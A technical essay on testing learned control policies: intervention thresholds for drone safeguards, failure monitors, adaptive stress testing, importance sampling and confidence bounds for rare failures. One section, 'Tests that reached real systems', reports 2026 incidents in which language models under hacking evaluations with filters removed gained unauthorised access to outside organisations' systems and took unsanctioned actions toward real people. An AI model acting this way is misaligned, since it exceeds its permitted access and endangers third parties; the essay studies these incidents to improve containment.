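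Fisac and colleagues also left the standard deviation unchanged in their prototype. This is conservative only for small shifts, although they call it conservative because new measurements reduce uncertainty. Suppose the new measurements halve the standard deviation. After a shift of one original standard deviation, a full update would give a λ of 0.97, while the prototype's method gives 0.83, which makes the safeguard more cautious. After a shift of three, a full update would give 0.02, while the prototype's method gives 0.15, which understates how badly the model has failed. With a threshold of 0.1, the prototype's method would not intervene until the shift reached 3.24 original standard deviations, although a full update would intervene at 2.60. Anyone who plans to use a low threshold should therefore update the standard deviation too.

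### A drone and a fan

Fisac and colleagues tried the framework on small four-rotor drones learning to follow a target height in a room, with the floor and a 2.8-metre ceiling as the limits. In the first flight, the learned controller began with all its settings at zero, so it dropped the drone from mid-air. The safe controller, which assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² either way, stopped the fall just above the floor. It had to keep intervening, which slowed the learning because measurements taken during a takeover showed little about how the drone responded to the learned controller's commands. After about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb away from the floor, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target.

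That flight did not use λ, but it supports the complaint that takeovers deprive a tester of evidence. The takeovers were also useful, because without them the drone would have hit the floor before learning anything.

The second flight used p = 0.95 and recalculated the bounds as data came in. After ten seconds of data, the new bounds were too narrow and the safe set was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bounds, λ fell, and the safe controller repeatedly took over to keep the drone away from the ground. Recalculating with 20 seconds of data corrected the model, and the safe controller no longer took over for lack of confidence. A very low threshold could have let the drone fly close to the ground using a model fitted to only ten seconds of data.

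The third flight is the closest to a stress test. A lighter drone followed a slowly rising and falling target, with its disturbance bounds fixed at ±2 m/s² rather than learned as a 95 percent interval. After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a floor fan pointed sideways and slightly up, so its effect was strongest near the ground. With the confidence check on, the safe controller took over when the measurements stopped fitting the model, and the drone stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. In a run without the check, the drone entered the airflow and hit the ground several times, then did so again when the target led it back.

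Someone testing for deployment would prefer the first result, but someone studying the learned controller in moving air would learn more from the second. The drone that avoided the fan gathered almost no data on flying near it. The other drone's crashes showed that the learned controller could not fly safely there and that the safe controller, still active at the edge of the safe set, could not prevent the crashes.

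Fisac and colleagues do not report λ0 for any of the flights. Readers therefore can't tell how much doubt the check allowed, or whether a somewhat lower threshold would have let the drone explore the edge of the airflow without hitting the floor. The comparison shows that the check can prevent crashes, but not which threshold to choose.

The fan test also left out the recalculation that had corrected the model in the second flight. With recalculation, the drone might have collected data at the edge of the airflow and gradually moved further in. A tester with enough time should try this before lowering the threshold. Low confidence is easier to justify when the tester wants to learn how the policy fails, or when conditions change faster than the safeguard can recalculate. Recalculation took about two seconds in the second flight.

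### Which end of the interval triggers the safeguard

Some safeguards estimate the probability of failure and intervene when it gets too high. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes one that monitors the values a learned policy assigns to its possible actions, which are estimates of the reward from each. A random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on earlier runs, uses the pattern of these values to estimate the probability that the current run will end in a safety violation. The disagreement among the trees gives a 95 percent interval around that estimate.

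They compared three rules, under which the monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval, the estimate, or the lower end, respectively, reaches 50 percent. They tested the rules on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks: getting a weak car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving on a highway. The table gives the average time step of the alarm and the number of false alarms.

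| Task | Upper end | Estimate | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | step 21, 2 false | step 33, 1 false | step 44, 1 false |
| Cart and pole | step 41, 11 false | step 49, 2 false | step 57, none false |
| Highway | step 4.0, 46 false | step 4.2, 40 false | step 3.6, 38 false |

All three rules use the same interval and the same limit, but they treat uncertainty differently. Under the upper-end rule, the policy keeps control only while the whole interval is below 50 percent. Under the lower-end rule, it loses control only when the whole interval is above 50 percent. If the interval includes 50 percent, the policy therefore loses control under the upper-end rule and keeps it under the lower-end rule. A buyer can't tell from "95 percent confidence" alone whether a safeguard is cautious or permissive.

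The highway averages look odd because the lower end can't reach the limit before the upper end in the same run. The lower-end rule probably missed some of the violations that the upper-end rule caught late. Even the upper-end rule missed 19 of the 59 highway violations, although it caught every violation in the other two tasks.

For a stress test, the lower-end rule would usually give the policy more time. In the cart-and-pole task, it waited about 16 steps longer on average than the upper-end rule. An average of 83 steps then remained before the violation, but only eight remained in one run. Whether eight steps are enough depends on the backup, which the experiment didn't include.

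Zolfagharian and colleagues could count false alarms only because they let every run continue to its end after an alarm. If a backup had taken over, they couldn't have known which of the interrupted runs would have ended in a violation. Setting λ0 from evidence poses the same problem, because you can't tell from runs that stop at the threshold whether it was too strict. In a simulator, runs can continue past the threshold without causing real harm.

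The gap between the rules also depends on a software setting, the number of trees, because the interval's width is proportional to the spread of the trees' predictions divided by the square root of that number. Using four times as many trees would roughly halve the width without any new evidence about the policy. A tester who wants the safeguard to act later can get a clearer effect by raising the 50 percent limit. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried limits of 25 percent, which gave earlier alarms and more false ones, and 75 percent, which gave later alarms and more missed violations.

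Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same trade-off in video streaming, where a learned policy chooses the picture quality and a simpler rule serves as the backup. A safeguard that is too sensitive switches to the backup in the conditions where the learned policy works best, while one that is too tolerant keeps using the learned policy in conditions the training didn't cover. They think the right setting should be found by experiment for each policy and backup.

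Their safeguard also waits for several warnings in a row, three in one version, so that a single noisy measurement doesn't cause a handover. If each step had an independent 5 percent chance of a false warning, the chance of false warnings at all three of any given steps would be 0.0125 percent. But successive measurements usually resemble one another, so the real benefit is smaller. A tester could use this method to reduce needless takeovers without lowering λ0, provided the policy can't do serious damage while the safeguard waits.

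### What a failure costs during a test

A low threshold is easier to defend when a crash destroys only hardware that the tester can replace. Suppose a crash destroys a $300 drone and a needless takeover wastes a flight worth $100. The break-even rule gives a threshold of 300/(300 + 100), or 0.75. In the wind example, the learned policy would keep control until the estimate had shifted by about 1.3 standard deviations. The same drone might need a threshold of 0.999 when flying over a crowd.

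The $300 figure holds only if a crash harms nothing except the drone, which depends on containment. Fisac and colleagues list precautions from earlier robotics experiments, including a trained pilot who could take over a helicopter by remote control, an empty track for a sliding car, and a safety net around an aerobatic drone. They warn that handovers to pilots are notoriously prone to accidents. A net, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time.

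Even a small chance that the containment fails can add more to the expected cost of a crash than the hardware does. If there is a 1 percent chance that the net won't hold a crashing drone, and an escape would do $1 million of harm, the expected cost of a crash rises from $300 to $10,300 and the break-even threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.99. If the chance were 0.01 percent, the threshold would be 0.80. A tester therefore needs a good reason to trust the containment before choosing a low threshold.

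### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, two organisations disclosed that tests they ran with safeguards removed had affected real systems. Both were testing the hacking skills of language models, which act by issuing commands to a computer. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous behaviour. Testers switch these filters off to find out what the model can do, which is close to setting λ0 at zero.

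*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had each believed that the test machines had no internet access, and the models had been told the same in their instructions, but a misunderstanding had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in April, but nobody noticed until July, when Anthropic began its review after a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

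Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would easily meet a 5 percent or even a 0.1 percent failure limit at 99.9 percent confidence. That rate was still too high, because a company that runs so many tests will eventually find even a rare gap in its containment. The runs were also not independent. Four of the six came from the same exercise and reached the same organisation, so thousands of clean runs elsewhere gave little assurance about that exercise.

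In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools and the conditions would be realistic. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

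AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Nobody had set up monitoring for the tests as they ran.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the case caused by a misconfiguration from the one that followed a deliberate decision to give a model internet access. Checking the network before each test might have caught the misconfiguration, but it would not have prevented the other case, because the network was set up as AISI intended. AISI needed to reassess whether that setup was still safe for each new model.

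Neither organisation concludes that testers should leave the safeguards on. Anthropic says it removes them to measure what the underlying model can do, and that this is safe only with appropriate containment. It also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, a test with the safeguards on would have been safer but would have missed the behaviour. The case for a low threshold still holds, but the incidents weaken any version of it that assumes containment will work, since both organisations specialise in this kind of testing.

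They also show why a tester can't rely on the policy's good behaviour as part of the containment. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic now requires its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, keep hacking tests offline by default, and monitor the models continuously. In September, AISI published a study of similar unsanctioned behaviour by a newer model in simulations. For language models, simulation is probably the closest equivalent to a safety net, although a model may behave differently if it recognises that its environment is simulated.

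### When to stop, and what to restore

The tester should decide before the first run what will end the test. For the drone, this could be the third crash or any crash outside the net. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm, and Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found signs of internet access. Both acted quickly once they knew, but a stopping rule works only if someone is watching for the event that triggers it.

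A tester can limit the damage by stopping a test after bad results and still report a bound at the planned confidence level, although stopping after good results can make the bound invalid. Suppose the plan is to fly 100 times but to stop at the third crash, which comes on flight 40. The standard Clopper-Pearson calculation for 3 failures in 40 flights gives an upper bound of 18.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. This bound is still valid, though slightly too high. It would fall below the true crash rate only if the third crash came unusually late, which is no more likely than an unusually low number of crashes in a test of fixed length.

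Before deployment, the engineers must raise the threshold again, because the tradeoff that justified 0.75 in the net no longer applies. If the new threshold is 0.999, they must also raise p above it and recompute the safe set with wider bounds. The deployed system will then differ from the one they tested, with the safe controller taking over more often and in different places. In the first drone flight, control switched rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe set. Flights at the low threshold can show how the learned policy behaves in a gale, but to certify the deployed drone, the engineers need new rollouts with the final values of p and λ0.

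## Searching for failures, and what the results say about ordinary use

Engineers certifying a drone need rollouts drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, but to learn how it fails, they can choose the conditions themselves and keep changing them until something goes wrong. They don't need to choose a confidence level δ for the failures they find this way. If a particular gust drives the drone into the ground, and does so again when the engineers repeat it, they have shown that the policy can fail.

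A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The zero-failure rule works because an unsafe policy would probably fail at least once in a large random sample. In a search, the engineers or their software pick each run, so nobody knows how likely an unsafe policy was to pass every run. Ten thousand clean runs from a search give no bound by themselves, because the policy may be safe or the search may have missed its failures.

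### A low bar for a second look

Some searches screen a wide range of conditions first and then rerun the suspicious ones. Under the break-even rule, even slight suspicion can justify a repeat run. If a repeat costs $5 and a dangerous condition that reached deployment would cost $5,000, a repeat is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing such a condition.

Suppose engineers divide wind, load and height into 1,000 combinations and fly each one three times. The policy fails 30 percent of the time in ten of the combinations and 1 percent of the time in the rest. If the engineers flag every combination with at least one failure, they will catch between six and seven of the ten on average and also flag about 29 of the others. If they wait for two failures, they will flag almost none of the others but catch only about two of the ten. Flagging after one failure therefore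 finds about four more dangerous combinations but requires about 29 extra follow-ups.

The follow-up has to use new runs because the original ones make most of the flagged combinations look too failure-prone. Every flagged combination failed at least once in three flights, so each appears to fail at least a third of the time, but about 80 percent of them fail only once in a hundred flights.

### Adaptive stress testing

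Nearly any policy will fail in a hostile enough environment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane too late for anyone to avoid it. A developer learns more from failures that could plausibly happen, so the paper's method searches for the most likely path to a failure.

At each time step t, the search picks a disturbance x_t, such as a pilot's command. The simulator supplies p(x_t|s_t), which measures how likely that disturbance is in the current situation s_t. Among all the runs that end in failure, the search tries to find the one with the largest product

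Π (over the steps t of the run) p(x_t|s_t).

A learning algorithm receives ln p(x_t|s_t) as its reward at each step. If the run ends in failure, it also gets a bonus. Otherwise it gets a penalty that grows with how far the run was from failure. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product of the step probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, a higher total reward means a more likely failure. The penalty steers the search towards near misses before it has found any failure.

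Lee and colleagues applied this to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and gave them prototypes as sealed programs. The researchers couldn't set the disturbances directly, so their search chose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. Replaying the seeds reproduces the encounter exactly.

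The search builds a tree of seeds. At each point in the tree it either adds a new seed or returns to the one with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the estimated reward from that seed onwards, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. Once a run leaves the tree, the simulator finishes it with random seeds, and the result updates Q at every step along the way.

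A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft and 2,000 simulated encounters from each starting position, the search found a near collision from 18 of 100 positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 encounters from each position, it found one from 25 of 100. In one pattern, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb and followed the same advice, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

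In a separate comparison of two-aircraft encounters, plain random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time. That test used the same 100 starting positions throughout, which probably handicapped random sampling, since most of those positions may have been hard to turn into a collision.

The 18 percent is the share of searches that succeeded, so it isn't a failure rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters based on US radar data, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in 0.017 percent, about a thousandth of the search success rate. Even this ordinary rate varied with the set of encounters, and was 0.036 percent in a second set and 1.9 percent in a third.

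Adding up the likelihoods of the failures found does not give the failure rate, because the rate depends on all the failing paths, including those the search missed. One two-aircraft path had a probability density of 5.3 × 10^-18, which helps to rank it against similar paths.

A comparison between two systems is more reliable because the same search is applied to both. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was to replace, and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found near collisions with only ACAS X from 10 of them and with only TCAS from 22. If each system had been equally likely to be the one that failed in each of these 32 cases, a split at least this favourable to ACAS X would occur about 2.5 percent of the time. Earlier random sampling also favoured ACAS X.

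Later work changed the learning algorithm and the systems under test. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, looked for inconsistencies in the routes that aircraft computers predict. Their search scored each run only at its end. It found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and those failures were more likely to occur.

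Sidrane (2021), in *Safety Assurance for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, notes that searching with a neural network can't guarantee finding the worst case, and asks how anyone would know when such a search has tested enough. She proposed measuring the network's confidence in different regions, on the idea that high confidence would mean enough samples there, but she was still checking whether those confidence estimates were reliable. Until someone shows that they are, a search that finds no failures is still a reason to try a different search.

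### Importance sampling for rare failures

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous conditions, but it corrects for how much more often it samples them, so it can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. A failure in condition x counts as p(x)/r(x) failures, where p(x) is the condition's probability in ordinary use and r(x) is the probability that the tester draws it. Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of weight for actions instead of conditions.

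Suppose gusts occur in 0.1 percent of a drone's flights, and the policy fails in 30 percent of gusts and never in calm air. Its true failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A tester who samples ordinary flights needs about 333,000 to estimate this rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. If the tester instead simulates gusts in half the flights and gives each gust failure a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, about 570 flights are enough.

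This saving depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. Suppose the policy also fails once in 1,000 calm flights, which raises the true rate to 13 in 10,000. The tester has a 75 percent chance of seeing no failure in about 285 calm flights, in which case the estimate will be close to 3 in 10,000 and its standard error will look small. If one calm flight does fail, its weight of almost 2 adds 35 in 10,000 to the estimate. The tester therefore needs a separate bound on the failure rate in calm air before relying on the small standard error.

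When nobody knows where the failures are, the tester can use the cross-entropy method to find a suitable r. The method simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failure, shifts the sampling towards them, and repeats. Researchers had already used both techniques to speed up tests of automated vehicles, but Lee and colleagues object that they don't use the step-by-step structure of a run. The weights also become very large again when runs are long. A practical compromise is to find failure paths with adaptive stress testing first, then sample around them with known probabilities.

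### Boundary-focused sampling

Adaptive stress testing suits failures that develop over time. For a robot arm that picks up objects, an object's friction and weight may matter more than the order of events. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a tool from the company AgentAI that maps where a controller stops working as such conditions change.

The first stage spreads simulated runs evenly over eight conditions, including friction, mass, size and the number of obstacles. It then divides each continuous condition into ten bands and keeps those in which the controller succeeds 30 to 70 percent of the time. The second stage samples only within those bands, with 30 percent of its runs on slippery objects of at least half a kilogram. Runs near a 50 percent success rate are the most useful for locating the boundary between success and failure because their outcomes are the hardest to predict.

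In each of two stages, Kim ran 10,000 simulations of a Franka arm with a scripted controller. A statistical model fitted to the first stage had an AUC of 0.754, meaning it had a 75.4 percent chance of giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Fitting the model to both stages raised the AUC to 0.780. The gain is small, and some of it may come from having twice as many runs. Kim also lists 0.754 as the result for 20,000 evenly spread runs, the same figure as for the first 10,000 alone. The second stage covered 31.1 percent of the boundary zone, but Kim had expected even sampling of the narrowed ranges to cover about 40 percent.

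The success rates show how much the choice of conditions matters.

| Conditions for the scripted controller | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the full ranges | 10,000 | 33.3 percent |
| Focused on the boundary | 10,000 | 63.9 percent |
| Fixed suite of industrial scenarios | 68 | 100 percent |

If the 68 scenarios were random draws from a factory's work, the absence of failures would imply a failure rate of at most 4.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Over the full ranges, the scripted controller failed two-thirds of the time. The factory's operators can't tell which figure applies without knowing how often the factory handles each kind of object.

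Kim fits a formula for the friction at which half the runs succeed, given the object's mass m in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for the second. Kim suggests deploying the arm only for objects with friction above 0.49, but that is another 50 percent threshold, which means many objects just above it would still fall or jam. According to the model behind the formula, no combination of friction and mass in the tested range reaches 95 percent success. Boundary sampling helps find where performance collapses, but an owner with an ε of 1 percent needs to find where failures drop to 1 percent, which takes many more runs further from the boundary.

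The boundary runs did not test any learned policy. Kim separately ran seven learned models on the 68 scenarios, and all failed every time, although one had succeeded in 97.65 percent of runs in a different simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators and rules out a fault in the test equipment because the scripted controller succeeded. That control is incomplete because the learned models also depended on camera images and on software that converted their outputs into movements. Both are worth checking, since the models failed even on the easiest scenarios.

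### Reweighting by ordinary conditions

To turn results from chosen conditions into a failure rate for ordinary use, the tester needs the operational profile, which is the distribution of conditions the system meets. If the conditions fall into separate classes, and class i has a share p_i of operation and a failure probability q_i, then

failure rate in use = Σ p_i q_i.

Suppose the drone fails in 30 of 100 flights in gusts, and gusts make up 0.1 percent of its operation. Gusts then contribute 0.001 × 0.30, or 3 in 10,000, to the overall failure rate. Even if the failure rate in gusts is 38 percent, its 95 percent upper bound, the contribution is less than 4 in 10,000. Reporting the 30 percent figure as the drone's failure rate in ordinary use would badly misrepresent its safety.

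The other 99.9 percent of operation, in calm air, needs separate evidence. After 100 calm-air flights without a failure, the 95 percent bound on the failure rate in calm air is 3 percent, about a hundred times the contribution from gusts. To show that the total failure rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the tester can allow each of the two bounds a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong. The bound for gusts is then 40 percent, which adds 0.04 percentage points to the total. That leaves 0.06 points for calm air, which requires about 6,140 flights without a failure.

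Testing in the ordinary mix would take only 2,995 flights without a failure. But gusts alone cause 3 failures in 10,000 flights, so the drone has a 59 percent chance of failing at least one of the 2,995. Testing the classes separately takes about twice as many flights, but the known weakness in gusts no longer determines the result.

Whether the gust failures matter depends on ε, the failure rate the owner accepts. If ε is 1 percent, the drone could crash on every flight that meets a gust and still use only a tenth of the allowed failures. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the drone has to fail less often in gusts or avoid them. At a coastal site where 5 percent of flights meet gusts, the same failure rate in gusts causes 1.5 percent of all flights to fail.

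### When the test mix differs from the real one

The tester may not know the operational profile precisely, or the profile may change. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out how much this can loosen a bound based on a test without failures. They wrote for nuclear protection systems, where each kind of plant incident is a class of demand. The protection software at Sizewell B, for example, went through 5,000 simulated demands.

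If the tester runs n_i tests in class i, the chance that all of them succeed is

Π (1−q_i)^(n_i) ≤ e^(−Σ n_i q_i).

The tester can rule out any set of failure probabilities that makes a clean record less likely than δ. All the sets that remain satisfy Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/δ). Among these, the highest failure rate in use occurs when the failures are concentrated in the class with the most use for each test it received. This gives the bound

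max(p_i / n_i) × ln(1/δ).

When the test mix matches real use, p_i/n_i is 1/N for every class, where N is the total number of tests, so the bound reduces to the usual ln(1/δ)/N.

The example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes, with only six in the rarest. The table gives the 95 percent bound when that class is as rare as expected, and when it becomes common and the largest class shrinks by the same amount.

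| Tests | Share of the rarest class in use | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 | 0.2 percent | 0.10 percent |
| Original 3,000 | 10.2 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 300 more in the rarest class | 10.2 percent | 0.22 percent |
| 300 more in every class | 10.2 percent | 0.10 percent |

The formula gives 5.1 percent for the second row because its bound is slightly too high when a class has few tests. At every confidence level, the formula multiplies the bound by the ratio of the new share to the old one, which is 51 here. A stricter δ therefore gives little protection against a change in conditions, and extra tests in the rare classes work far better.

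Stress testing can therefore help certify a policy even when it finds no failures. Suppose a better drone flies 3,000 times in calm air and 100 times in gusts without failing. At 95 percent confidence, the bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.1 percent, and three gust flights would have been enough for that. With the other 97, the bound stays at 0.1 percent even if gusts become about 33 times as common. If the drone had flown only the 100 gust flights, the method would give no useful bound, because the drone might always fail in calm air.

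Bishop and Povyakalo's method still requires the tester to define the classes correctly and to draw the tests within each class as they occur in use, so tests chosen by a search don't qualify. The bound applies only when no test has failed, so the drone with 30 gust failures needs the separate calculation above.

### Stress tests as a claim of improvement

Under IEC 61508, a service record counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, so an engineer couldn't cite a drone's past flights through a hundred gales to show that it can fly in calm air. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. A small change in conditions can ruin a system's reliability, but they argue that this is rare and that the earlier record should still count, though somewhat less.

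They treat a stress test as a claim that ordinary use is no more dangerous than the test. If s_i is the share of class i in the stress test, the claim is

Σ p_i q_i ≤ Σ s_i q_i.

The inequality holds under two conditions. Each class must contain the same mix of situations in the test as in use, so that q_i doesn't change, and the test must shift weight towards classes in which the system fails more often. If both conditions certainly hold, 299 random runs under stress with no failures show with 95 percent confidence that the ordinary failure rate is at most 1 percent, even if none of the runs are calm.

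The second condition is easiest to defend for physical limits. For example, a motor that can hold a drone against a strong wind can hold it against a weak one. Design faults are less predictable. Salako and colleagues say that, for such faults, experience with earlier systems can support only a claim about expected failure rates, and this system may not match them.

Learned policies mostly belong in that weaker category. Suppose a drone's policy was trained almost entirely in wind and fails in 0.5 percent of gusts but 3 percent of calm flights. A stress test in gusts alone would underestimate its failure rate in calm air by a factor of six. Few engineers would have guessed that a second red object would make the ice-pouring arm more likely to fail.

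### How much a clean record elsewhere can contribute

Salako and colleagues assign the claim of improvement a probability φ, leaving a doubt of 1−φ to cover mistakes such as misjudging which conditions are stressful. They then apply conservative Bayesian inference.

Their worked example moves a driverless car from one city to another, but the same calculation applies to a move from a stress test to ordinary use. The company wants 95 percent confidence that the car causes at most one death per 100 million miles. It is already 90 percent sure, for each city, that the car is 100 times better than that. It is 95 percent sure that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. Their formula gives these requirements:

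| Miles without a death in the first city | Miles without a death needed in the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 200 million | 26 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Without any evidence from the first city, the company would need 75.5 million miles in the second. A short record in the first city slightly raises that requirement, and a moderate one cuts it by more than three-quarters. A very long record raises it again, because the worst-case prior includes a 5 percent chance that the car is nearly perfect in the first city but just misses the target in the second. Each failure-free mile in the first city makes that possibility more probable.

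Salako and colleagues agree that this belief is unreasonable, but none of the company's stated premises rules it out. The company therefore has to find evidence for a premise that does. For a drone, that evidence could come from similar policies that the same team had tested both in gales and in ordinary use.

The result is also very sensitive to φ. If the company were 97 percent sure of the claim instead of 95, about 154 million clean miles in the first city would remove the need for any in the second. If φ were only 80 percent, below the 90 percent confidence in the car, its exact value would make no difference to the requirement in this example. Raising φ, a judgement about similarity, by two percentage points can thus remove the need for at least 17 million miles of driving, so an assessor should ask for the history behind φ before accepting it. Salako and colleagues recommend basing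 φ on records of similar systems, such as how often a supposedly easier environment turned out to be worse.

### When a clean stress test supports deployment

A stress test with no failures can support a claim about ordinary use if the tester draws the runs at random from a fixed set of conditions and tests the same policy that will enter service, with the same intervention threshold. The tester also has to connect the stress conditions to those of ordinary use. If the operational profile is known and every class of conditions has some tests, the tester can do this by reweighting the results, without claiming which conditions are harder. Otherwise the tester needs a claim of improvement, with evidence for φ.

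For most learned policies, reweighting is the better choice, because calm runs are usually the easiest to collect. A team that can fly its drone 100 times in a gale can normally fly it 3,000 times in still air, so it doesn't have to argue that still air is easier. The claim of improvement is more useful for failures too rare to measure in either setting, such as road deaths.

When the stress test reveals failures, the owner can change the operational profile. Suppose the drone stays on the ground whenever the forecast predicts gusts, and the forecast misses one gust in ten. Gusty flights then make up about 0.01 percent of all its flights instead of 0.1 percent, and failures from gusts fall from 3 in 10,000 flights to 3 in 100,000.

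## Whether the stated confidence can be believed

If engineers state many bounds at 99.9 percent confidence, at most about one in a thousand should be false. The binomial calculation behind such bounds has performed well when researchers repeated it in simulation. But it depends on independent rollouts and an accurate simulator, and other kinds of bound also depend on the distribution of errors having a particular shape. If any of these assumptions is false, the actual error rate can be hundreds of times the stated one.

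### Predicting rare human behaviour

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that robots working near people need guarantees with δ below 10^-8. A car that stays safe in each 10-second stretch with probability 0.999 would have a safety violation about every three hours of driving. At δ = 10^-8, it would drive continuously for about 32 years between violations. They estimate from US accident data that the rate for human drivers is below one in 10 million. The lowest δ they could find in published work on planning around people was 0.001, and several methods used 0.01 or 0.05.

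Their δ is the share of real paths that leave the region, or tube, in which a planner predicts another car will travel. This miss rate is different from the error rate of a test, so a car can fail to meet their standard even if a tester has measured its miss rate with near certainty.

Several prediction methods were tested on the highD dataset, which researchers recorded by flying drones over German motorways. Each example was a 10-second path. The methods were given the first two seconds and the positions of nearby cars, and had to predict the remaining eight seconds.

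The researchers made the task as easy as they could. Every test path had close matches in the training data, within two feet over the first two seconds, so no method was tested on an unfamiliar situation. They gave each method the driver's intended lane. They counted a miss only if it happened within two seconds, since a real planner would have updated its prediction by then.

The Gaussian model, which assumes that deviations follow the normal curve, was roughly right only for miss rates of 1 percent or more. Below that it was badly wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that learned models' probabilities for rare events were often off by several orders of magnitude. Combining two, three or four Gaussians didn't help at low miss rates.

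A model can be accurate at 1 percent and useless at one in a million. Suppose sideways drift has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for 99 percent of drivers and 1 metre for the 1 percent who are distracted. A single normal curve fitted to all the drivers has a standard deviation of 0.223 metres.

| Width of the tube, in standard deviations | Miss rate according to the normal curve | Actual miss rate |
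|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 2.58 | 1 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 3.29 | 0.1 percent | 0.49 percent |
| 5 | 0.00006 percent | 0.27 percent |

At five standard deviations, the actual miss rate is about 4,600 times the predicted one. More data from the same drivers would not fix this, because the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Cheng and colleagues also found wrong predictions with artificial data, where one kind of added noise made misses more than ten times as common as predicted and another made them much rarer. On the motorway, the tube at five standard deviations was so wide that it reached into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for another car to drive alongside.

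The drone safeguard that computes the run-time safety confidence λ also relies on a normal distribution. An intervention threshold λ0 of 0.999 therefore depends on the tail of that distribution, where the driving data did not fit. Wind may fit better than driver behavior does, but engineers would need to measure it to find out.

### How much data rare events require

Quantile regression fits the smallest tube that contains the desired share of the training paths, without assuming a shape for their distribution. On the highD data, it beat the Gaussian model for miss rates above 10 percent but got worse quickly below that, because very few training paths lie outside a tube that should contain nearly all of them.

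Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest miss rate their method could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend continued, accurately predicting a miss rate of 10^-8 would take trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical lower bound with the same scaling, which suggests that another method of learning the tubes would not need much less data.

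The scenario approach was more trustworthy, with about 5 percent of test paths falling outside its tubes when the theory allowed 14 percent. But it was also limited by data, and with 40,000 paths it could guarantee a miss rate no lower than about 10^-4. Generative models, which produce random imitations of human paths, are limited by computing time instead. At 0.05 seconds per path, checking a miss rate of 10^-8 for a single prediction would take at least 100 million paths and about two months of computing.

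These results are strong evidence against quoting a tiny δ from a fitted curve, but weaker evidence that safe driving near people is infeasible, because a missed prediction seldom causes a crash. If one miss in a thousand led to a collision, a miss rate of 10^-5 would be enough for a collision rate of 10^-8, and the data required would fall from trillions of kilometres to billions.

A large fleet can also measure its crash rate directly, without a perfect model of human drivers. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 3.9 billion stretches of 10 seconds. Three crashes with a serious injury or death come to less than one per billion stretches, well below 10^-8. If every crash counts, the IIHS figure of 1.28 per million miles is about 9 per 100 million stretches, which is above 10^-8. Whether Waymo meets the standard therefore depends on which crashes count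 as violations.

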